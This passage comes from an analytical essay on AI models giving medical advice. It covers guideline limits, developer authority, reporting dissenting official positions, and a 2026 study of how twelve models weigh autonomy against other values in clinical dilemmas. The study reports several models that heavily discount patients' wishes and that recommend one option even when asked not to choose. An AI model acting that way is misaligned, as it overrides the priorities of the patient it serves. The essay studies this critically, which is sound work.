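Kaul and Khurshid's case against guidelines also applies to the combined rule, because the model would still pass on a panel's recommendation most of the time. They argue that guidelines don't describe the best treatment for each patient. Panels write guidelines for people to read, so the decision trees have to stay simple and rarely cover unusual circumstances, such as a patient who doesn't take her pills. Guidelines also take years to write, and doctors are expected to reconcile them with newer evidence and their own experience.

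Kaul and Khurshid's main example is an 87-year-old woman whose swollen feet were a side effect of her heart drug. They gave her case to ChatGPT for Clinicians, ChatGPT for Healthcare and OpenEvidence, and none of the three recognised the side effect. In another example, based on a real patient at the Mayo Clinic, OpenEvidence relied on 2018 guidelines that use a widely available proxy measure, and ignored the more precise laboratory results in the patient's record. It didn't mention that newer guidelines might treat those results differently. Kaul and Khurshid criticise this reasoning but don't claim that the final plan was wrong.

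This objection is much stronger for an elderly patient on five drugs than for a healthy newborn, the kind of patient the vaccine schedule was written for. A model can reduce the problem by checking what the guideline assumes. For the 87-year-old, it could have asked whether any of her drugs causes swelling before suggesting a higher dose of another. But a model that has learned mostly from text may not know when to depart from a guideline, so it should raise the question with the patient's doctor and leave the prescription unchanged.

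### Developers as unelected authorities

Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", applies equally to a company whose AI model tells people that their public health agency is wrong.

The combined rule limits the company's power because the model always reports the law and the official recommendation accurately. The model contradicts a public body only on questions of fact, and it names the studies so people can check them. The parent in Texas learns what the CDC, the AAP and the president each recommend, and she makes the decision.

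This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone at the company still picks the peer bodies and the reviewers, and those choices affect what a very large number of people read about their health. Following the national agency wouldn't avoid the problem, since that is also a choice, and in November 2025 it would have meant misleading parents about autism. The company would still have this power, but it could make it easier to challenge by publishing the list of bodies and the result of each review, and by letting outside medical organisations nominate the reviewers.

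### Weak claims and official names

Reporting several positions can make a poorly supported claim look credible. A parent who reads that "the CDC and the AAP disagree about vaccines and autism" will probably conclude that the science is unsettled.

The model should include the CDC's position, because a parent who has seen the page may otherwise think the model is out of date or hiding something. It can begin with the finding that vaccines don't cause autism, then mention that the CDC's page now differs and that the studies don't support the change. With puberty blockers, where the evidence doesn't settle the choice, the model has to give the competing recommendations more equal space.

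The model also has to decide which positions to report. A workable test is whether the people who hold a position have published evidence that others can examine. This test includes researchers who challenge official bodies, as Hooker did in 1957, and excludes people who sell bleach as a cure without such evidence. Andrew Wakefield would also have passed it in 1998, so the model must explain how strong the evidence is.

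### Choices that depend on values

People who agree on the facts may still want different treatments, and a model may not share the priorities of the patient or the doctor. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each once.

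The researchers scored every option on four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option got +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. The difference between the two options' scores on a value is Δ. They then found the weights, *w*, that best explained each model's choices:

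log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

A model that repeatedly overrides patients' wishes in order to protect them gets a low weight on autonomy. The researchers converted the weights into percentages that total 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models were within the range of the individual physicians' weights. Several of the twelve models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results for particular products matter less than the pattern.

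The models' consistency is more worrying than their average priorities. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and was no less consistent on those that divided the physicians. A patient who asks the same model again will therefore seldom get a different view. The models usually mentioned considerations on both sides before choosing, so their answers may have seemed more open than they were.

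The scoring is fairly unreliable. When other physicians rescored the options, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the scores, and the ranking of the four values stayed the same for just two of the twelve models. The comparison with the physicians was more robust to the rescoring. But those physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and nobody asked patients, so 43.7% isn't the right weight for autonomy either.

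For choices like these, a model should set out the options and ask what matters most to the patient before it recommends anything. The models in the experiment didn't do this by themselves. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one option, though the prompt still described only two options.

Asking a second company's model could help more with values than with facts. Kim and colleagues found that models share many factual errors, but in this experiment the models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. Somebody would still have to decide which models to consult and how to combine their answers, and Chandak and colleagues point out that this is a value judgement.

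It's also unclear how well a model can adopt a patient's priorities once it knows them. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas so that the details about values favored the opposite choice. Three leading models changed their recommendation only 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the same dilemma twice. Some of the original recommendations may have been right in both versions, but a patient who tells a model what she cares about can't assume that its advice will change.
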